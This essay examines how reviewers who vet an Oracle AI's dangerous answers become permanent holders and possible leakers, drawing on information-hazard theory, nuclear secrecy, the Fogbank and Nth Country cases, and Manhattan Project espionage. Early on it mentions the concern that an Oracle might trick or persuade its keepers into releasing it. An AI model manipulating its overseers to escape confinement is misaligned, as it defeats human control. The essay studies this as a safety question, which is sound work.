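# Reviewers of dangerous information as lasting holders and possible leakers of it

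## Why does checking a dangerous answer create a new risk?

A reviewer of dangerous information reads it to decide whether other people may have it. A reviewer who concludes that something is too dangerous to release has already learned it, and no employer can take that knowledge back. How much this matters depends on what the information is, how many people read it, and how they behave for the rest of their lives.

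The difficulty is greatest with an Oracle, an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions in text. Researchers proposed the Oracle as a cautious way to use a machine far more intelligent than its makers. Much of the writing on Oracles concerns the danger that one might trick or persuade its keepers into letting it out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a short companion to a longer 2011 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, is mostly about that danger and treats an Oracle as safe if it stays confined and answers accurately.

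Part of this standard's appeal is that people who disagree about nearly everything else could agree on it. Builders of an Oracle need only make it truthful and keep it in its box, whereas builders of a machine that acts for itself would have to give it somebody's values. The paper illustrates this by noting that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi has no bearing on whether an Oracle is safe. But a safe Oracle would also give Hitler accurate answers. The paper briefly acknowledges that owners could put Oracles to destructive use and that the answers "might in themselves be dangerous", then returns to the safety of the machine itself. Reviewers are needed because somebody has to decide which accurate answers may be released.

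### How a true answer can do harm

The usual name for this risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so a perfectly honest Oracle can still produce information hazards. It also covers information that might spread, so a dangerous answer known to five people is already a hazard, even if all five keep quiet.

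Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the four digits that switch off a family's alarm. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough. For example, the idea that holiday photographs posted online show which houses are empty contains no address, but any burglar can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already public. If a museum left a side window open all summer in full view of the street, a newspaper column about it would reveal nothing new, but it would draw thieves' attention to that window among the many they could consider.

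An editor can remove four digits from a document and release the rest, but removing an idea is much harder. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it. A reviewer who has read a long answer may therefore remember the dangerous part as a single sentence.

### Judging means reading, and reading is disclosure

Suppose a lock manufacturer asks an Oracle why one of its most popular models sticks in cold weather. The explanation is correct and useful, but it also shows how anyone could open that model without a key. Nothing in the question indicated this, so a person has to read the answer to find out that it is dangerous.

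Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. A reviewer is in a similar position, because he cannot know how dangerous an answer is until he has read it, and by then he holds the information. But Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, objected that a buyer can often know in advance whether information is relevant to him, and that the real uncertainty is whether the seller can get it and will report it reliably. Similarly, an Oracle's keeper can see the subject of a question before anyone reads the answer, and can decline to ask about some subjects at all.

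Arrow thought that buyers who judge a piece of information by the average value of its class would buy badly. A keeper who released or refused whole classes of answers unread would make similar mistakes, withholding many harmless answers in the suspect classes and releasing an occasional dangerous one in the others, such as the answer to the lock question. So sorting by subject reduces the number of answers that someone must read, perhaps by a lot, but someone must still read the rest. Designs that limit what a reader sees, for instance by allowing the Oracle only a few fixed replies, deserve separate treatment.

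United States patent law already treats this kind of inspection as a disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (2017), the Commissioner of Patents must let defence agencies inspect any application whose publication might harm national security. Everyone who inspects it signs a dated acknowledgment, which goes into the file. The agencies can then have the Commissioner order secrecy for renewable periods of up to a year. If they show that examining the application might itself endanger the national interest, the Commissioner must keep it sealed. Congress evidently thought that even examination by patent officials could sometimes be too risky.

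*Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table the Federation of American Scientists built from Patent and Trademark Office reports, lists 6,471 of these orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 of them that year and rescinded 40 others. The total does not measure how many people hold grave secrets, because it counts orders rather than people and many of the orders concern export control. Each order does, however, cover an invention that at least one inventor still knows.

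The main difference between a patent and an Oracle's answer is that the inventor already knows the patent's secret, so patent inspectors only add a few readers. If the Oracle has worked out something nobody knew, the first reviewer to open the file becomes its first human holder (a holder is anyone who knows the hazardous content, reviewer or not). When the content is already in libraries, a handful of reviewers add very little risk, apart from any attention hazard they create by singling it out.

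Whether review adds risk depends on the alternative. A panel is much safer than releasing every answer unread, which would expose everybody to the dangerous ones. It is riskier than not asking the question or deleting the answer unread. Almost all of the added risk comes from the answers the panel refuses to release. It hardly matters that five people read an answer early once it is public, but a refused answer remains secret, and the panel presumably refused it because it would be useful to a wrongdoer.

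### Why knowledge is unlike a key

An organisation that stops trusting an employee can cancel a badge, change a lock and check that every numbered file is on its shelf, but it cannot take back what the employee remembers. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of August 1813 about whether ideas can be property, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the receiver of an idea "cannot dispossess himself of it". He added that sharing an idea leaves nobody with less of it, as one candle lights another without growing dimmer. Jefferson liked this about ideas, and Arrow counted the ease of spreading information as an advantage if the aim is to make the best use of what people already know. For a hazardous answer the same properties are a disadvantage, because a reviewer cannot unlearn it and can easily pass it on.

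Two practical problems follow. First, nobody can revoke an exposure, meaning a person's learning of hazardous content. Second, nothing goes missing when the content is stolen. A missing folder leaves a space on the shelf, and even a thief who only photographs the folder needs a camera and a few minutes alone with it, either of which a guard might notice. A holder who explains the lock trick over dinner needs only a listener, who can explain it to someone else the next day. The organisation that set up the review doesn't find out until people start using the trick to open locks.

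The usual official definition of an insider includes former reviewers, even one who retired ten years ago. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who "has or had" authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers as well as senior staff.

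### How content gets out

A leak is any transfer of the content, deliberate or accidental, to someone not authorised to have it. A reviewer may volunteer the content to an adversary out of belief in the adversary's cause, for money, or out of resentment. CISA describes many insiders as wanting to "get even" over a missed promotion or a dismissal.

A reviewer may also publish from conscience. Someone on the lock panel could reasonably think that householders have a right to know that their front-door locks don't protect them, since they could then buy other locks. CISA attributes intentional threats to personal gain or grievance, but a reviewer who publishes out of duty may have neither motive. Screening for debts and grudges would probably miss this reviewer.

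In other cases, an outsider approaches the reviewer. CISA uses the term "collusive threats" for cases where one or more insiders work with an outsider, often after criminals have recruited them. Outsiders can also coerce a reviewer, even a loyal one, if they find out what the reviewer knows. Bostrom called this the knowing-too-much hazard.

Much leaking is unintentional. A reviewer may tell a colleague too much, or mistype an email address and send the document to a competitor, which is one of CISA's examples. CISA advises that organisations can make such accidents rarer but cannot prevent them completely. Information also spreads when people move between firms, as Arrow observed. A former reviewer who joins another lock company will find it hard to design locks as though she had never read the answer.

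Finally, reviewers can leak information through their behaviour. Arrow remarked that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and the same is true of using it for self-protection. If all five reviewers change their front-door locks in the same week, a neighbour may guess why. The panel's decision can reveal as much. Bostrom warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

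When a review panel refuses an answer, the refusal can be a strong signal that the answer is dangerous. Suppose outsiders expect one question in a hundred to have a dangerous answer, and the panel refuses every dangerous answer and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 questions, it will refuse 100 dangerous answers and 198 harmless ones. An outsider who learns of one refusal should then raise the chance that the answer is dangerous from 1 per cent to about a third. If the panel refused half of all harmless answers, the chance would rise only to about 2 per cent. Outsiders therefore learn more from a refusal when the panel is more accurate. The panel can weaken the signal only by keeping the questions secret or by refusing answers that would have done some good.

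### One answer and a panel of five

An imaginary organisation with ordinary staffing reviews the lock answer. Two system administrators look after the computer that stores the answer, an assistant prepares papers for the panel, and five reviewers vote.

| What happens | New holders | Holders in all |
|---|---|---|
| The Oracle writes the answer to a file, which nobody has opened | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant opens the file to check that it is complete and prepares the papers | 1 | 1 |
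| Five reviewers read the answer | 5 | 6 |
| One reviewer, unsure whether the trick would work, describes it to a locksmith | 1 | 7 |
| The panel meets, and a minute-taker writes down the reasons for each vote | 1 | 8 |
| An administrator restores the file after a disk fault and reads it to see that it is intact | 1 | 9 |
| The panel votes four to one to withhold, and the chair tells the manufacturer | 0 | 9 |
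| The organisation deletes the file, the backups and the minutes | 0 | 9 |

Nine people end up knowing how to open the lock, including four who never had a vote. Nobody in the story acted maliciously, though the locksmith should perhaps have been on the panel from the start. The second administrator could have read the file at any time but has not, so she is an insider but not a holder. The organisation can know this only from its access records.

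The manufacturer's staff are not in the count because they do not know the trick. But they do know that a question about a sticking lock produced an answer that four out of five people would not release, so their engineers now have a good reason to take the lock apart.

A rule like the one in the U.S. Code, requiring a signature from everyone who sees the content, would produce nine signatures if everyone obeyed. The locksmith's is the most likely to be missing, because he heard the trick in conversation and never handled the file. After the deletion, the signatures would be the organisation's only record of where the answer still exists.

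There would have been only five holders if the reviewers had prepared their own papers, kept no substantive minutes and consulted nobody, and if the administrators had not opened the file. Getting below five means using fewer reviewers or showing them only part of the answer.

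## Does a reviewer ever stop knowing what they read?

An organisation cannot make its reviewers forget what they read, but they may forget some of it on their own. Suppose that twenty years later someone questions the nine people who learned the lock trick. The locksmith, who handles locks every day, will probably remember it exactly. The minute-taker may remember only that this model of lock had a weakness involving cold. How much her forgetting reduces the risk depends on what a burglar could do with what she still remembers.

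An Oracle's answer may contain tables of measurements, or forty steps in a fixed order, and few readers could recite those a week later. Jefferson's remark that nobody can dispossess himself of an idea was about ideas, not details like these.

### What a team remembered without its papers

Britain's atomic bomb project is a useful test of memory because able scientists had to write down a dangerous secret without their notes. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. They left their written records behind under an agreement with the Americans, and in 1946 Congress ended the collaboration. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), when Britain started its own project in 1947, members of the old team helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain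 copy the American bomb without repeating the work.

The British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos could clearly list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But they had forgotten the numbers, and had to repeat experiments whose detailed results had stayed at Los Alamos. They also knew much less about how to make the components than about what the finished ones should be like, partly because no member of the team had worked on every aspect of the bomb. Copying the bomb took five years, longer than developing the original. Planners in 1944 had imagined a British atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce.

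Forgetting doesn't explain all of that delay. Other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff, the country had less to spend on producing the nuclear material, and the project's leader changed the design midway because he was worried about its safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of what people forget than of how much forgetting slows a project. The people involved had also worked with the secret, whereas a reviewer might spend only an afternoon with an answer. The reviewer would presumably remember even fewer of the figures, but could still grasp a principle in that time.

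Klaus Fuchs, who had been passing the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union, remembered far more than the rest of the team. MacKenzie attributes his outstanding memory to his spying. Unlike his colleagues, Fuchs had also taken written material out of the laboratory. Forgetting therefore gives the least protection against a reviewer who means to leak from the start, since he can rehearse the answer and write it down that evening. It gives more protection against a reviewer who was loyal when he read the answer but decides to leak it fifteen years later because he is in debt.

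Whether a reviewer remembers something depends on its length as well as the type of content. Most people could remember a family's four-digit alarm code for life by repeating it a few times, but almost nobody could remember a sequence of four thousand digits, though both are pure detail.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that whole societies can lose dangerous knowledge too. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody could. Their standard example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but few could explain, and which parents don't teach through a list of instructions.

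They argue that explicit knowledge held in many libraries will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but that tacit knowledge decays when people stop practising it and is learned mainly by working side by side. If making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and everyone stopped making them for perhaps two generations, the skill could die with the last people who had it. Their successors would still have the textbooks and diagrams, but would have to reinvent much of the craft. In this qualified sense, the world could "uninvent" the bomb.

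The history of Los Alamos supports the premise that skill matters. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The recruits of 1943 already had the idea of the bomb and most of the relevant physics when they started. Much of the remaining work was engineering that they had expected to be easy.

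Copying a bomb design also proved hard. Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945, and Stalin gave their work very high priority, but they still took four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. United States officials have said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design. Pakistan still needed several years to master a central part of it, and one official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which doesn't guarantee success on the first attempt.

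MacKenzie acknowledged the weaknesses in this evidence. The Soviet project, like almost all the others, had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so its length doesn't measure the difficulty of design alone. He and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the designers insisted that computer programs could not replace judgement gained through testing. The designers may have wanted to discourage a ban on nuclear tests, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about judgement. Most of the designers had experience only of sophisticated weapons, and a crude one might need much less skill. In their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

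People on both sides of the disarmament debate have taken the loss of skill seriously. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes in its magazine how its staff work to keep weapons knowledge from being lost.

### The material that America forgot how to make

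The best-known case of actual loss concerns Fogbank, a classified material in the US Navy's W76 warhead. In 2000, the government decided to make it again to refurbish old warheads. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the country's warheads, had lost almost all its institutional knowledge of the process. Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* attributes the loss to poor records, the retirement of many scientists who understood the process, and the closure of the original plant, which the government shut partly because the material is so hazardous.

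The recovery was slow. By March 2007 engineers had a tentative process, but the material had problems in the final tests. In September the agency made the work a top priority, but that attempt also failed. About a year later, after spending another $69 million, the agency found a process that worked, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months after that.

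Sources disagree about how much of this was forgetting. A March 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the agency had managed the Fogbank work badly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cited the report to argue that poor planning had contributed at least as much to the trouble as any shortage of trained people. The centre was opposing politicians who used Fogbank to argue for new weapons facilities, so it had reasons to play down the loss of expertise, and they had reasons to exaggerate it.

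Even if forgetting was the main cause, the loss lasted only about eight years from the decision to restart. The engineers knew from the beginning that the material could exist, that somebody had made it in quantity, and what it was for. They lacked the procedure and the craft that went with it.

Fogbank also differs from a reviewer's case because the organisation lost the knowledge when individuals left. When a review panel withholds an answer and deletes the file, the organisation deliberately discards the content, but the reviewers leave with it in memory. They have learned only the explicit part, since nobody acquires a craft by reading about it, and they can remember that part without practice if it is short.

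### What three physicists did with an idea

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves thought the belief that nuclear weapons work would be very hard to lose. MacKenzie again compares this to riding a bicycle. Watching other people ride doesn't teach anyone how, but it shows that riding is possible, and a child whose older sister has learned is less likely to give up after a few falls. Britain's first test in 1952 undermined the feeling in France that only a superpower could build a bomb. Knowing which American methods had succeeded also let later projects pursue one of them instead of several. A reader can remember that sort of knowledge as a single sentence, and it can save years of work.

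The Nth Country Experiment came close to measuring how much a competent person can do with what they have read. In the early 1960s American officials worried about an unknown "Nth" country getting the bomb, and in 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret test of how hard that would be. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has compiled what is known about the test. Livermore gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory wanted people who did not already know the subject.

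The participants could use anything unclassified, including the laboratory's library and its help with computing. The organisers expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, and about three person-years of the participants' combined time. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. They chose the more difficult of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two critics of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, observed that a real government might have cared more about quick results. After the participants' final briefing at Livermore, the laboratory told them their bomb would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

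Nobody built the design, and the experimenters had assumed a country with factories, workshops and a supply of nuclear material. A typical estimate of the cost of the reactor and processing plants alone was $60 million, and running them would have taken several hundred people. The result is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, in which a design is much easier to get than the ability to build it. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, also doubted that just any three physicists would have done as well. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics.

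The participants thought they had two advantages over the scientists of the 1940s. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on related physics and engineering. The experiment can't show how much each advantage contributed, because Livermore had no second team that had the same library but didn't know anyone had succeeded. Still, it is strong evidence that an able person who knows the goal and can read related publications can work out a great deal of detail that nobody gave them.

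This is a problem for review panels, because the experts best able to judge an answer are also best able to rebuild the parts they have forgotten. An expert who forgets the figures may need only a month of free time to work them out again, while a layman probably couldn't recover them.

### Short recipes and patient teachers

Nuclear weapons are a favourable case for the view that dangerous knowledge decays, because making one takes an industry, but many harmful things don't require one. The lock trick takes a steady hand and perhaps an hour's practice on a lock bought for the purpose, and any burglar who hears it can supply both. When the instructions are short and the skill they require is common, the loss of craft doesn't prevent misuse, because enough people will always have that skill.

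A more general reply is that technology can replace skill. MacKenzie acknowledged that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise skills or build them into machines. By the 1990s, a purchased computer could routinely do calculations that had once occupied rooms full of people at Los Alamos. He used Iraq to test whether buying such technology was enough. Its government had searched the literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment and software it wanted, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid had set the programme back in 1981, but MacKenzie also cited a shortage of skilled people.

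The machines Iraq bought could not show their operators what they were doing wrong, but a very capable Oracle might be able to. Somebody could follow its instructions, describe the failure and receive a correction, over and over, which is a good part of what an apprentice gets from a master. The student would still have to practise, because nobody learns to balance on a bicycle from an explanation alone, and some skills may be impossible to describe. But if much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit had never been written down because nobody had both the knowledge and the patience to do it, a good enough Oracle would lower the barrier considerably. We can't tell from the history of the Cold War by how much, because the teachers were all human and the ones who knew most were under orders not to teach.

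Such a system would also weaken the protection that forgetting gives. A former reviewer who has lost every figure may still remember what the panel asked, and could put the same question to another Oracle. His memory would be most useful to others while few of them had thought of the question. Once many people had access to an Oracle willing to answer it, he would add little beyond drawing their attention to the question, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

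### Why a reader cannot go back to working in the open

What a reviewer reads may influence her own work after she has forgotten the details. Suppose a reviewer who designs locks reads about a secret weakness and three years later thinks of a new mechanism that happens to avoid it. Neither she nor anyone else can reliably tell whether she would have thought of it anyway. This mixing of secret knowledge with her own ideas is called contamination. A competitor who studies the new mechanism may also work out the weakness it avoids.

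The organisers at Livermore designed their experiment around this problem. According to the National Security Archive, the participants had to avoid all contact with classified information and could communicate with their overseeing committee only in writing. Frank explained that in person, raised eyebrows or surprised expressions could give secrets away. Even so, the final report had to include a section on what the participants had known about nuclear weapons beforehand, and on possible leaks they had come across in the laboratory and in print.

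American law treated any weapon design the three produced as secret from the moment they created it, so the laboratory gave them security clearances at the outset. Although they had worked only from open sources, they could not publish their design. MacKenzie and Spinardi, by contrast, sought no clearance for their interviews and did not ask about the design features of particular weapons, which left them much freer to write about what they learned.

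Holders can also reveal what they know by reacting to other people's work. In 1979 the United States government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing a writer's conjectures about how hydrogen bombs work. It failed, and MacKenzie notes that the attempt drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A former reviewer faces a similar difficulty when she is asked to referee a paper that comes close to the withheld answer. If she objects, the authors learn that they are close. If she lets it through, she may be helping to publish what she once voted to withhold. Declining the invitation is safer, but if she declines only papers on one subject, an attentive editor may notice. A lifetime secrecy agreement can forbid her to disclose the answer, but she will still know it when she judges other papers.

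Companies use clean-room engineering to make a product compatible with a competitor's without copying it. One group studies the competitor's product and describes what it does in writing. Somebody checks that the description contains none of the protected design, and a second group, which has never seen the original, builds a new product from the description alone. Companies treat everyone who has studied the original as permanently contaminated and never let them work on building the new product.

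Applying the method to a dangerous answer would bar reviewers from later doing open research or commercial work on the subject they review. That is a lot to ask of experts, and it would discourage some of the best from serving. The method also depends on having something harmless to pass between the groups. A company can describe what a product does without revealing how it works, but with an idea hazard, a description of what can be done may already be the dangerous part.

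### Which exposures last

| What the answer contains | What an honest reader probably keeps for years | What could bring back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something is possible | All of it | Nothing needed |
| A general method or idea | The core, if the reader understood it | Thinking it through again |
| A short detail, such as an alarm code | Often nothing, unless the reader uses or repeats it | A note |
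| Long tables, sequences or procedures | The purpose and a rough outline | Notes, expertise and a good library, or a capable AI |
| Practical skill | None, because reading does not teach it | Practice or a teacher |

In the first two rows, exposure is permanent in practice. The fourth row is less reassuring than it looks, because an expert can recover forgotten material on their own and a dishonest reader can avoid forgetting it.

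A reviewer who never forgets a secret is a lasting risk only if the secret stays useful. A family that learns its alarm code has leaked can change it in a minute, and the old code is then useless to anyone who memorised it. A lock manufacturer can redesign a flawed model, but the old locks will stay in people's doors for decades. Nobody can change a fact about nature, so a reviewer who has learned a simple, general way to exploit one remains a risk until a defence exists or the secret gets out by another route.

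An editor preparing a dangerous answer for review would naturally black out the figures first. This helps against a reviewer who plans to copy them, but other reviewers would forget most of the figures anyway and will remember what is left.

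## How did cleared people leak the secrets of the Manhattan Project?

At least four people, including Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Los Alamos was a guarded laboratory in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. All four worked there and had got past whatever checks the authorities made. Los Alamos is one of the few cases in which we can compare how many people held a dangerous secret with how many leaked it, although both numbers are rough.

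*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the three countries and that only "a few hundred" of them could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. The staff didn't explain how they reached the smaller figure, which seems to cover people who knew how to produce the nuclear material as well as people who knew how to design the weapon. The number who knew the design was presumably smaller still. Most of the 3,000 or so technical staff at Los Alamos cannot have been among the few hundred.

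Many of the 200,000 did not know that their work had anything to do with a bomb. The committee's staff thought that the average employee, even if he was disloyal, lacked the technical education to understand the main secrets and pass them on. A successful spy had to be a specialist with access who was willing to betray his country.

### Four people at one laboratory

Fuchs was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain after Hitler took power. Late in 1941 or in 1942 (accounts differ), he learned that the war work he had agreed to do was atomic research, and he contacted Soviet intelligence through another Communist. He went to New York in December 1943 to work on separating uranium, and to Los Alamos in August 1944. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division there, later told a newspaper that Fuchs "knew everything we did". Fuchs gave his couriers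 written, quantitative information about the bomb and the uranium process, and continued after 1946 from Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

The Americans never vetted Fuchs. According to the FBI's file on the case, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on an assurance that British security had cleared everyone in the British mission. The FBI had agreed in April 1943 not to investigate the project's people unless military intelligence asked, and nobody asked about Fuchs. The British knew that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist, but they couldn't check the claim. Prime Minister Clement Attlee said afterwards that the Gestapo had "accused everybody of being a Communist". But Fuchs told his courier he was afraid that British intelligence would find the Gestapo's file on him in Kiel.

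Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, and his professors recommended him to the project. He didn't know what it was for until he reached Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian John Earl Haynes said that Hall tried to contact Soviet intelligence while on leave in the autumn of 1944 and had some difficulty finding it. Hall's college roommate made the first trip to collect his information. It was less detailed than Fuchs's, but the Soviets could use it to check what Fuchs had told them.

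The Army sent David Greenglass to Los Alamos in 1944 because he was a machinist. He had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. He made parts for the bomb without knowing what they were for until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had learned it from the people who were recruiting him. The main recruiter was his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a Soviet spy ring in New York. Greenglass handed over sketches, descriptions, a list of the laboratory's scientists and a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. A Soviet officer once asked him for a formula, but he couldn't provide it.

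The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering. He arrived by December 1944 and worked on the bomb's electrical circuits and on preparations for the first test. Carr and McGehee (2021), two of the laboratory's historians, wrote *The fourth atomic spy* in response to claims that he had done the most damage of the four. They concluded from laboratory documents that he had only a limited view of the project and that Fuchs knew far more. They don't say how Seborer made contact with the Soviets or exactly what he gave them.

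Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all brought in through ordinary wartime recruitment. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy accepted that the work could not wait for exhaustive checks. The checks were also aimed mainly at spies from enemy countries. Haynes said that American counterintelligence worried most about German spies, then about Japanese and Italian ones, and only then about agents of the Soviet Union, an ally.

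### Why need to know didn't stop them

Groves relied heavily on the need-to-know rule, which let cleared people see only what their jobs required, and on compartmentalisation, which divided a secret so that each person held only part of it. Many scientists disliked both. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, tried to find a compromise between Groves's system and the completely free exchange that most of the scientists preferred.

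The rule worked on most employees, who had little to give away. But it could not stop a spy whose job required him to know almost everything, and the laboratory barely applied it to Fuchs. Oppenheimer wrote that the British mission had complete access to all information and reports, even on work in which it had no direct part.

Karl Cohen, who had led a group of theorists at Columbia University and worked with Fuchs in New York, doubted that dividing the information would have helped much. He thought Fuchs understood the theory of the uranium process well enough to reconstruct the American programme "from only scattered pieces of information". British theorists had also worked on every part of the problem at home, where information was not divided in this way. Cohen thought that by the end of 1943 Fuchs had as full a picture as the most senior Americans.

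Greenglass got around the rule in other ways. He found out things far beyond his duties. An outsider was also able to tell him what he was making, because by then Soviet intelligence knew more about the laboratory's purpose than some of the people working there.

Compartmentalisation is weaker still when several holders leak to the same recipient. Haynes pointed out that the Soviets had a senior scientist in Fuchs, a junior scientist in Hall and a machinist in Greenglass, whose reports could confirm and complete one another. A review panel that gave each member a different part of a dangerous answer would have the same weakness if one buyer reached two of its members.

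The Soviets applied a need-to-know rule of their own. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all at Los Alamos at the same time, but none of them knew that the other two were spying, so none could have given the others away if caught.

### How the spies were found

Soviet intelligence was short of couriers, so it told Harry Gold, an American chemist who was travelling to New Mexico to meet Fuchs, to collect material from Greenglass on the same trip. Haynes called this a terrible mistake, because one courier could now lead investigators to two spies at the same laboratory.

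After the war, American codebreakers in a secret effort called Venona began to read some Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. The cables led the FBI to look for a source in the British mission. In August 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the project in 1947, sent the bureau a document by K. Fuchs that matched one the Soviets had received in 1944. Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950, and he described his courier. FBI agents suspected Gold, searched his home and found a map of Santa Fe, which he couldn't explain. Gold confessed and told them about an Army sergeant in Albuquerque. The sergeant was Greenglass, who also confessed and named Rosenberg.

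Hall escaped conviction because he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him and the government would not reveal Venona in open court. An informant led the FBI to Seborer, but Seborer had already moved to the Soviet Union.

| Spy | First offered or passed secrets | Investigators identified him | The public learned of him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Late 1941 or 1942 | 1949 | 1950 |
| Hall | Autumn 1944 | Early 1950s | Mid-1990s |
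| Greenglass | Late 1944 | 1950 | 1950 |
| Seborer | Date not public; he reached Los Alamos by December 1944 | 1955 | 2019 |

Colleagues were little help in finding Fuchs. FBI agents interviewed physicists who had known him, and almost all were astonished that he had been a spy. He followed security rules scrupulously and rarely offered an opinion. Martin Deutsch remembered nearly every scientist at Los Alamos discussing whether to tell the Russians everything, with or without Washington's permission. Fuchs was the only one he could recall staying out of these discussions. If Deutsch was right, anyone listening for disloyal talk would have suspected many other scientists before Fuchs. But hindsight may have shaped his memory, since Victor Weisskopf remembered Fuchs mildly defending the Russians in arguments.

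Deutsch also said that somebody at a party in England at Christmas 1948 mentioned that Fuchs had once belonged to the German Communist Party and that British security was looking into it. This is hard to reconcile with Attlee's claim that only a totalitarian secret police could have found Fuchs out, although knowing that he had been a Communist was not the same as knowing that he was a spy.

Security officers did catch other people during the war. The FBI had bugged the house of a Communist Party organiser in California and heard Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist, offer to help the Soviets. Weinberg lost his place on the project. When agents saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey meeting a Soviet officer, the Army activated his reserve commission and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Haynes explained that counterintelligence officers usually care more about stopping a loss than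 about convicting someone. The transfer kept Hiskey from learning more, but he still knew what he had learned in New York and Chicago.

Secrets also leaked from outside Los Alamos. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian part of the project, gave Soviet officers a written report and samples of uranium in 1945. The British arrested him the next year, after a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa defected with papers. May said that most of what he had passed on was soon to be published. The Joint Committee's staff replied that he had known a great deal that was still secret in 1951.

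Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked in Canada, fled with his family to the Soviet Union in September 1950. He always denied having been a spy, and in 1951 the Joint Committee's staff had no proof that he had been one. They still counted him among the betrayers, reasoning that Moscow now had everything he remembered.

Some sources remain unidentified. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), lists several known only by code names, such as MAR, QUANTUM and ERIC. One man known as FOGEL, and later as PERSEUS, turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons, to the regret of his handlers. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found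 out who he was. Historians also know very little about the operations of Soviet military intelligence, which ran its own spies. Any leak rate based on the known names is therefore a minimum.

### Volunteers, and what they were worth

According to OSTI, most of the spies acted from ideology, and they usually approached the Soviets themselves. Fuchs and Hall, who supplied the most valuable information from Los Alamos, did both. Soviet agents instead picked out Greenglass and May as Communists with useful jobs. Money seems to have mattered little except perhaps to Greenglass, who took $850. The Soviets made May take $500. The Joint Committee's staff believed that the Soviets pressed small sums on their spies partly so that they could blackmail them later.

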